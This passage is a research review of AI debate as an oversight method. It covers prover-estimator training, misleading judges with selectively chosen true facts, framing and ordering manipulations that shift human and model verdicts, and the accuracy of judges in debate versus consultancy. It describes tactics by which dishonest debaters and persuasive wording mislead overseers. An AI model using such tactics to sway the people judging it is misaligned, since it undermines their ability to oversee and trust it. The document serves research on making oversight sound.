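In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate and found that neither role learned reliably. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and they also tried models with three and eight billion. Stronger models took the place of the human at the end of each debate.

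The researchers updated the estimator every training round, scoring it by the squared gap between its probabilities and the truth. They updated the prover only every fifth round, because the theory assumes an estimator that has already adapted to the prover.

| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities. | Its scores fluctuated widely and did not consistently improve. |
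| Small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. | The subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. |
| Each side adapts to the other. | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. |
| The final judgement is reliable. | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. |

The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave almost every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

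Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory may not produce it in training, and that model size doesn't fully explain the failure. The first conclusion is reasonable, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right strategies. The second is stronger than the experiment supports. The models were very small, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. If the prover hardly changed, the experiment can't show what a prover would do after learning to respond to the rewards.

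Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on labels for the subclaims, whereas in the original protocol a human judges only the last claim. They kept the debates short and never tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so their study doesn't show whether the protocol stops obfuscation. They say their results do not refute the protocol. They recommend first making sure the final judgements are reliable, then training the estimator alone, and only then letting the two models adapt to each other.

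### Misleading a judge with true facts

A debate can also mislead the judge when every statement in it is true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which each debater can reveal N facts, all of them true. The judge knows exactly how to weigh each fact, but stops after 2N facts and ignores the possibility that the debaters chose them strategically.

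Suppose that 20 independent studies each double the odds that a drug works, and that one study divides the odds by eight. Together they multiply the odds by 2^20/8, or 131,072, so the drug almost certainly works. But each debater can cite at most two studies. Alice cites two that double the odds, and Bob cites the one that divides them by eight. A judge who started at even odds now puts the probability that the drug works at one in three, even though everything the judge heard was true and the judge weighed it correctly. If each debater could cite four studies, the probability would rise to two in three.

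Kovařík and Carey prove that the right answer wins in their model if the question depends on no more than N facts, because the honest debater can then reveal all of them. One more relevant fact can be enough to make the result as wrong as possible. They describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **One side has more to show.** A machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and the judge gives each part a 50% chance. Alice can show that five of them work. Bob talks about anything except the other five, and the judge ends up giving a working machine a 1 in 32 chance.
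- **The verdict keeps flipping.** The debate is about whether a machine has an odd number of faults, and faults are rare. After each new fault the judge assumes there are no more, so whoever reveals the last one wins.
- **One side can stall.** Bob reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. Alice has to use a turn to reveal the fix, or several turns if it takes several facts to explain.

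Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from the truth if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the debaters' scores. This test would catch the problem in the debate about the number of faults, but not in the debates about the ten parts and the drug, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer whichever side speaks last.

A richer form of debate should do better. In this model Alice can't say that 20 of the 21 studies favour the drug, but in an ordinary debate she could, and Bob would have to accept or dispute the claim. Kovařík and Carey expected such general claims to be critical to the success of debate. These claims save time and create commitments that an opponent can test for consistency. But they also let a debater assert a lot without showing the grounds for it, which is how Bob hid the factor of N.

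*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a debate ends with the right verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

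## How far presentation alone moves the verdict

Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can change human judges' verdicts by choosing how to frame and order true facts. They took debates about detective stories, rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, and checked whether more people voted for that side.

### Rewriting one side of a detective debate

The debates cover four short mysteries about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and school trophy. In each debate, one language model accuses the real culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. Both debaters have the whole story, but the judge reads only the debate. Each side makes three speeches to set out the facts, argue its case and answer the other side. Debaters may interpret the evidence but not invent any.

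Liu and colleagues produced one plain debate and 16 altered versions for each of four stories, or 68 debates in all. They made the altered versions by applying four kinds of change to either the true side or the false side, with two versions of each. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the real culprit.

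| Change to one side's speeches | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: builds its later arguments around the facts it opened with | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity: uses more words and adds a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon: uses technical or legalistic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy: reasons in a way that commits a common fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
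| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift of 8.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). None of the four separate estimates is statistically significant, because only about 75 people judged each kind of change. The data also contain no evidence that one kind works better than another.

The presentation changes helped whichever side used them, whether or not it was right. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the votes when it used them and 49.7% when its opponent did. The pooled shift is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points.

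The first speaker also won 70.8% of the votes in the plain debates, so manipulating its speeches gained it nothing. All of the visible change came from manipulating the second speaker. This could be chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates and the 70.8% could easily be off by ten points. But the 8.6-point estimate comes from a model in which manipulation helps both speakers equally, and the raw counts don't clearly support that.

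### Who spoke first

Judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was larger (75% versus 32%). Judges also sided with the manipulated debater more often when it spoke first (67%) than second (50%).

Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial effect of speaking order, but they never swapped the speakers within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the trophy and briefcase stories, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback and 66% for the necklace, compared with 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. Either the speaking order or the difficulty of the stories could explain this gap.

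### Noticing the manipulation

After voting, participants answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed some bias, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 88 of 297 people (30%) identified the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also identified the kind of manipulation.

The 88 who correctly identified the biased side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they were asked about bias after they voted, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

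These 88 people were no better at finding the culprit (52% correct, compared with 51%). That makes sense, because the manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so a judge who distrusts it will sometimes reject the correct answer. Knowing about the particular bias did not change how often people sided with the manipulated debater. Confident judges were slightly more likely to side with that debater.

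### The eight judges who cited a contradiction

Liu and colleagues also analysed 242 written explanations of the verdicts. Nine judges cited a contradiction, and eight of them had read a manipulated debate. Two of those eight (25%) sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 119 (63%) of the 188 other judges who explained their vote after reading a manipulated debate. Four of the eight (50%) identified the manipulated side, compared with 29% of the others.

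Liu and colleagues conclude that paying attention to a debate's logical structure can help judges. If so, a judge who looks for incoherence would be harder to sway with style. But eight people are too few to establish that attention to structure helps. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, before correcting for the several kinds of reasoning the researchers compared.

All nine judges had also read the easiest story, about the missing quarterback. The culprit is the quarterback's mother, who says his packed lunch was still on the kitchen counter, though it was in his school locker. The researchers' category covered any contradiction in the story or in someone's testimony, so a judge could have qualified by spotting the mother's lie, which solves the mystery, without catching either debater in a contradiction. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to plant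 contradictions in the debaters' own arguments.

Relying on good evidence didn't protect judges from manipulation. Those who based their verdict on physical evidence, such as the heel marks in the carpet in the necklace story, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But in the manipulated debates, judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

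### How much the experiment shows

The 8.6-point shift is probably larger than an arbitrary rewrite would produce, because Liu and colleagues showed people only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one model. They had six models judge each debate first, and generated a new version unless at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. They also told the debaters which tactics to use, so the experiment can't show whether debaters would learn them in training.

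Another limitation is that Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches and kept the other side's word for word, so the opponent couldn't point out fallacies added in the rewrite. That kind of rebuttal should be the part of debate that helps most, and a live opponent might reduce the effect.

Some of the changes affected more than style. The verbose debater gave an additional reason, which could reasonably persuade a judge. Anchoring changed where the argument repeated information, and the fallacies changed how the evidence supported the conclusion. Only the jargon condition changed just the wording, and its estimated effect of 7.2 points is compatible with no effect.

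The confidence interval also accounts for differences between participants but not between stories, of which there were only four. Overall, judges were right about 52% of the time, so these debates gave them little useful evidence. Style may matter less when the evidence is clearer. It could matter more if debaters tailored their arguments to a particular judge, which Liu and colleagues didn't try.

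### Order in model judges

The six models that screened the debates differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. For each model, 32 of the 64 manipulated debates favoured the side that the model had rejected in the plain version. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched sides in only 4 of these 32 debates and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13. GPT-5.4 switched in 23, almost as many as the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 24. The screening inflates these figures, but they suggest that a strong model's verdicts can still be easy to change.

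*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports similar results from a larger test of order, in which 21 models compared pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer as often as the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of this and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, more than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini at 1.3. The two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also highly consistent when they repeated the test, so a judge can look reliable because it makes the same mistake every time.

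This measure can understate the problem because errors cancel out when a judge wrongly prefers the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead counted how often swapping the answers' order reversed the verdict. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, this happened 32% of the time with the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of the time with the much stronger MiniMax models.

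However, weaker judges aren't always more sensitive to order. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models judged debates about Covid and climate claims. Whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

The advantage can also go to the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral and other subjective questions in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. But the second speaker had already read its opponent's latest argument, so it may have won by giving better replies.

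That experiment also suggests that presentation has a limited effect on the verdict. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge assessed each question 24 times, with different models arguing and with the order swapped. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favored the same position. The judge's existing opinion seems to have mattered more than who was arguing or how they argued.

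Order can also affect how well a judge follows the exchange. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested whether models rank the strength of arguments as a formal theory does, based on which arguments attack or support which. When the researchers rearranged the arguments without changing these relationships, Llama 3 70B did worse, which suggests that it had relied partly on the natural flow of the conversation. A judge like this might assume that Bob's remark about the seas answers Alice's question because it comes next.

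### Length and confident wording

Whether model judges prefer longer answers depends on how researchers test them. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but the answers being judged also differed in content, so the test couldn't show the effect of length alone. Yang and colleagues added meaningless padding to answers and measured a bias of 55% in the smallest Qwen judge and about 13% in the MiniMax models. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle both images and text were more sensitive to wordiness than to order.

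The direction of the bias varies between judges too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five judges preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, as they should. A debate judge that doesn't favor padding must still reward an extra sentence that answers an objection.

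People tend to trust confident language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that participants relied too heavily on confidently worded answers in every language tested. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than language models did. The researchers suggest this is one reason the models were more persuasive, though a confident tone may backfire when listeners know the answer is wrong. Research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise finds that confident speakers lose credibility once someone shows they were wrong. An honest debater could therefore make a confident opponent less credible by refuting its claims, provided the judge can follow the refutation.

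Persuasive wording can sway model judges even in mathematics. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models and found that such wording often raised the scores they gave to incorrect solutions. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant, gave scores up to 4.2% higher.

However, an argument doesn't need obvious rhetoric to mislead a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing misleading explanations. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each contained, and these ratings were almost unrelated to how far the explanations misled the judges. A judge taught to ignore flattery and appeals to authority could therefore still be misled by explanations that simply sound reasonable.

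### Flawed research that looks careful

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (*Tampered ML*, 2026) tested whether models can detect flaws behind reasonable-sounding detail. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a measurement that didn't match the claim. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs. They saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

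Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it did not refuse to answer. Older models generally did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately, but it was correct in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The same model showed almost no order bias when Norman and colleagues had it compare chatbot answers. A judge that passes an order test on easy material may still fail on harder questions, the kind debate is meant for.

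When models got only one order right, it was usually the one with the sound design first. They weren't just guessing, since in 92% of these cases Opus 4.6's reasoning for its correct choice identified the planted flaw, yet it chose the flawed design when the order changed. One model called a decision to exclude certain failures a red flag in one order, then praised the same decision in the other.

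The models' explanations show why they chose the flawed designs. Some treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. One model identified that a design leaked information it shouldn't have, but still preferred that design because it disclosed the leak, while the sound design left that procedure unspecified. Others defended a flawed choice as standard practice in the field, or repeated the design's own justification for it. Ebadian and colleagues identified these patterns by reading cases where the models chose wrongly, so the patterns illustrate the errors but don't show how common each one is.

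Stronger models do better on this test, and so do models that reason for longer. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Opus 5 matched or beat most other models at their best. Comparing two nearly identical designs is easier than judging one alone. When models had to score each design separately, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was again the best, scoring the sound design higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

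Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which lowers these scores. They also estimate from human reviews that 86% of the pairs are valid, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable choices. In most of the disputed pairs, reviewers considered the change a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

Many of the errors were avoidable. On the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. A debate opponent could give the judge this kind of help. But the researchers' hints were always true, whereas a debate judge may hear each side call the other's argument flawed and have to work out which side is right.

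## Whether debate makes human and model judges more accurate

If an opponent's objections are useful, people who read both sides of a debate should pick the right answer more often than people who read neither. Two experiments from 2022 found no such effect. Later experiments found gains of ten percentage points or more, but they differed from the early ones in several ways at once.

### Judges who could read the story

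*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used difficult questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters. They backed each argument with one to three short passages copied from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers. They all had 90 seconds with the full story. Some also saw the copied passages, and some saw both the passages and the arguments.

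Workers answered more accurately when they saw the passages, but adding the arguments didn't help further. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and passages, and 71.7% when the arguments were added. Longer arguments had a small advantage, with every ten extra words raising how often workers chose an answer by about 1.2 percentage points. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

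In the earlier study, the writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals to existing arguments. Ten writers wrote the rebuttals and earned a bonus when a judge chose their side. The team picked the 16 judges for their accuracy in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

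The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and copied passages, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. They abstained in about 7% to 8% of cases. When the team rewarded unsure judges more for abstaining, they were right 66.7% and 64.7% of the time, and wrong about 13% of the time in both conditions. None of the differences between reading and not reading the arguments was significant.

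In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of rebuttals supporting the right answer clearly addressed the opposing argument, as did 85% of those supporting the wrong one. Rewarding responsiveness would therefore have barely helped a judge tell which side was right. After the pilot, judges also reported watching for "logical inconsistencies", but skilled writers producing a few hundred characters may have left few to find.

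Some questions also had no clear answer. When a question asked about a story's mood, for example, a writer could make a reasonable case for either option. On factual questions, the writer defending the wrong answer had to lie or take facts out of context, and was at a strong disadvantage.

### Judges who could not read the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters after every round and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

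Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Most of the judges' errors in consultancies came from dishonest consultants, who deceived the judge 40% of the time.

The gain from debate disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared. Judges rated its engagement with its opponent's arguments 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for people. As a consultant, GPT-4 was also less convincing when it defended the wrong answer, with judges right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

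The result for human debaters is fairly fragile. Michael and colleagues added the consultancies several months into the project, when the participants were a somewhat different group. After they adjusted for differences in judges' skill, the advantage of debate only just remained significant (p = 0.0487).

Khan and colleagues found a gain in accuracy with AI debaters when they selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. Debates lasted three rounds, and neither debate nor consultancy transcripts could exceed 900 words. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, chosen from 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

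| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much but not all of the gap.

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard they selected for persuasiveness. As debaters became better at winning verdicts, judges became more accurate, because the debaters defending right answers improved more than those defending wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. This is good evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a debater can refute the lie with a quote the judge knows is genuine.

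### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the judge could see of the story | Rounds | Could the judge ask questions? | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 1 | No | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to five minutes | 2 | No | No |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what debaters quoted | Until the judge stopped | Yes | Yes |
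| Khan and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | 3 | In one version | Yes |

Hiding the text from some judges probably explains most of the difference. Judges who could skim the story were already right about three times in four and could ignore the arguments, while those who couldn't see it started close to guessing and learned almost everything from the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak models as judges of stronger ones, on tasks with and without hidden information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for judges who could see everything the debaters could. Debate compared well with consultancy but offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the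 same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. Elasky and colleagues used programming and grid puzzles in which judges could also see the whole problem, and found gains only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

Verified quotations matter too, since the copied passages were what helped in the first of the 2022 experiments. But the amount of quotation can't explain why debate beats consultancy, because Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%) than their debaters did (3.5%). The choice of quotations is a better explanation. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract from a dishonest consultant a key piece of evidence that an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote.

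Researchers could measure how much the arguments add to judges' accuracy by showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. None of Michael and colleagues' four conditions did this.

The length of a debate seems less important. Michael and colleagues thought that open-ended debates might discourage lying, because the opponent could always reply again. Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length and still made judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

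**Questions from the judge** aren't essential either, because Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with and without them. But they can keep a judge from being misled when there is no opposing debater. In one of Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the judge had to decide why people in a story became "changelings", whose bodies doctors adapt to other planets. The consultant argued for the wrong answer, that they wanted superhuman powers.

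The judge asked for the text between two quotations, and the consultant supplied all of it except one clause. The judge noticed the gap and asked again. According to the missing clause, hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, which supported the other answer, that convicts did it to shorten their sentences. Noticing the omission raised the judge's confidence in the right answer from 35% to 60%, and reading the clause raised it to 90%. In the final verdict, the judge cited the consultant's "dodginess around the quotes". The exchange took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues describe the outcome as atypical.

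### Claims about science, with no text to quote

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden story or verified quotations. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the claims in each pair in three rounds of simultaneous speeches of up to 100 words each.

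The 507 human judges were non-experts recruited online, and each took part in only one session. They first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. Then they chose between two specific claims. Here, the true claim was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded some research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

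After choosing an answer, some judges read a debate and others questioned a consultant, who defended the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others. Then they answered again. In one condition, the second question was about a different claim on the same general topic, to test whether what judges had learned carried over. In two other conditions, judges also discussed the debate afterward, either with other people for three to ten minutes or with two language models that took opposite sides.

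| Condition | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| One judge, debate, then a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
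| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the 92 people who each judged one debate alone. It remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.028), as did the gains from the two kinds of voting, but the other changes in the table did not.

The 92 judges in the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and about ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more errors to correct. Their final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups this small. The judges' switches between claims are better evidence. After a debate, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 of 80 switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong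 one.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. After debates, judges with high confidence were more likely to be right. In the ordinary debate and discussion conditions, 61% of all judges were right after reading, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more.

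Voting produced more accurate judgments than discussion. Discussion barely improved accuracy beyond what people had already gained from reading, though it made them more confident. The researchers obtained the voting results by sorting judges from the other conditions into groups of three who had read the same debate, then counting their votes afterwards. Because these judges were already part of the study, the voting results can't independently confirm that debate works.

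### Mixed results for model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the same debates to models that were weaker than the debaters. Most of these judges already got the facts right, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers added a general belief to each model's instructions, which was true in half of the runs and false in the other half.

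| Judge | No planted belief: before → after debate | Planted belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Only three of these ten changes were significant, and all three were gains. GPT-5.2 improved without a planted belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without a planted belief. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

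The averages don't show that the effect of debate varied with the judge and with whether its planted belief was true. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the planted belief was true, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Claude seems to have found support in the debate for whatever it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after starting with a false belief.

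The planted beliefs make these results hard to interpret. Each model was instructed to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

Panels of models generally didn't help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, accuracy did not change significantly. When they had to reach a consensus, it fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

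Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why debate helped models so much with Khan and colleagues' hidden stories and so little with claims they already knew about. It would also fit the human results, since few people have firm opinions about the policy history of supersonic flight. The researchers didn't vary the judges' knowledge directly, and people differ from models in other ways, so the explanation remains tentative.

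### Judges who start out with a false belief

In Carro and colleagues' debates, among people who judged alone, accuracy rose more for those who started with a false general belief. Their accuracy on the specific claim went from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half, while people with a true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covered Covid and climate change, more familiar subjects on which people are likely to have stronger opinions. The researchers grouped human and model judges by whether their views were mainstream or sceptical. Debate outperformed consultancy. People gained less accuracy than in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though they also started from a higher level. Models given human-like personas were more accurate than either people or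 models without personas.

Carro and colleagues think the strength of the planted beliefs may explain why their models did worse than Rahman and colleagues'. A persona may have left Rahman and colleagues' models freer to use what they already knew. If so, the high accuracy of judges with personas is weak evidence of whether debate can correct a judge who is sincerely mistaken.

The human results are more encouraging, because people in both studies brought their own beliefs. These results suggest that a debate can move some people away from a false belief, but it's unclear whether those people noticed a fault in the argument for it or learned a new fact from the other side.

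### How the right side wins

Higher accuracy means that the right side won more often. None of these experiments directly measured whether judges caught the wrong side contradicting itself or dodging a question, so the accuracy gains don't show that they did.

Carro and colleagues' debates couldn't have shown whether judges reward coherent argument over persuasive but incoherent argument, because the rules required both debaters, even when wrong, to keep to a coherent line of reasoning that matched their general position. The researchers feared that without this rule, a model trained to be truthful might drift towards its opponent's position and defend it in different words.

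In the debate about supersonic flight, for instance, the dishonest debater denied that anyone had built an aircraft that could fly reliably at supersonic speeds for commercial use, and concluded that there was nothing to ban. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the honest debater replied that Concorde began passenger service in 1976. A judge who had heard of Concorde could reject the false claim without finding any inconsistency in the argument.

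Some of the benefit of debate may also come just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* included a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from one consultant for each answer and the consultants never reply to each other.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
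| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Double consultancy, in which neither side responds to the other, produced nearly all of that gain on easy questions and a little over half on hard ones. The debaters' replies to each other therefore added at most 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

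Style may also contribute. Liu and colleagues found that presentation could shift human judges' verdicts towards either side, so a true answer can win because its defender writes better.

Michael and colleagues looked most closely at why judges went wrong. They labelled each wrong verdict in the human debates, about 24 in all, with one or more causes. The most relevant were:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
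|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% |
| The judge relied on superficial features of the honest debater's behaviour | 13% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% |
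| The honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% |

In about five of these debates, the honest debater was the one who failed to respond, and in about two it had said something false. Judges who held those faults against it applied a sensible standard that helped lead them to the wrong answer. The list doesn't include judges overlooking a contradiction by the dishonest debater, though some cases of inattention might have involved one. Because the researchers labelled only the wrong verdicts, they can't say how often judges got the right answer by catching a contradiction.

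Individual judges sometimes explained their reasoning. In one debate, the debaters argued over why a Russian spy named Pashkov had sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The honest debater said Pashkov wanted scapegoats, and quoted a scene in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater said Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and kept quoting the sale itself. The judge settled on the right answer with 99% confidence, explaining that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent "hasn't contested any of it".

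This judge rightly rewarded responsiveness. But the quotation about the invoice was strong evidence on its own, and might have settled the matter even if the opponent had tried to answer it.

In another debate, a judge caught a debater in a lie but reached the wrong verdict. The question was whether a character named Perat had manipulated a woman, Evelyn, or trusted her because she had fooled him. The second answer was correct, but the debater defending it lied, saying that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father. The opponent objected that only Perat and Evelyn had been on the balcony at the time. The judge saw that the debater who lied had no evidence of another woman there and had quoted a passage from after the shooting, and then gave the wrong answer a probability of 99%.

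Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts don't show which kind of reasoning is common. They do show that detecting a fault in an argument is different from finding the truth. In the second debate, the judge noticed a false and unsupported claim but still got the answer wrong, so whether the judge succeeded depends on which of the two is scored.

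Planting contradictions in finished debates would show how much judges penalise incoherence, provided that researchers planted them in the speeches of both honest and dishonest debaters. A judge who penalises only the dishonest debaters may be reacting to something other than the contradictions.

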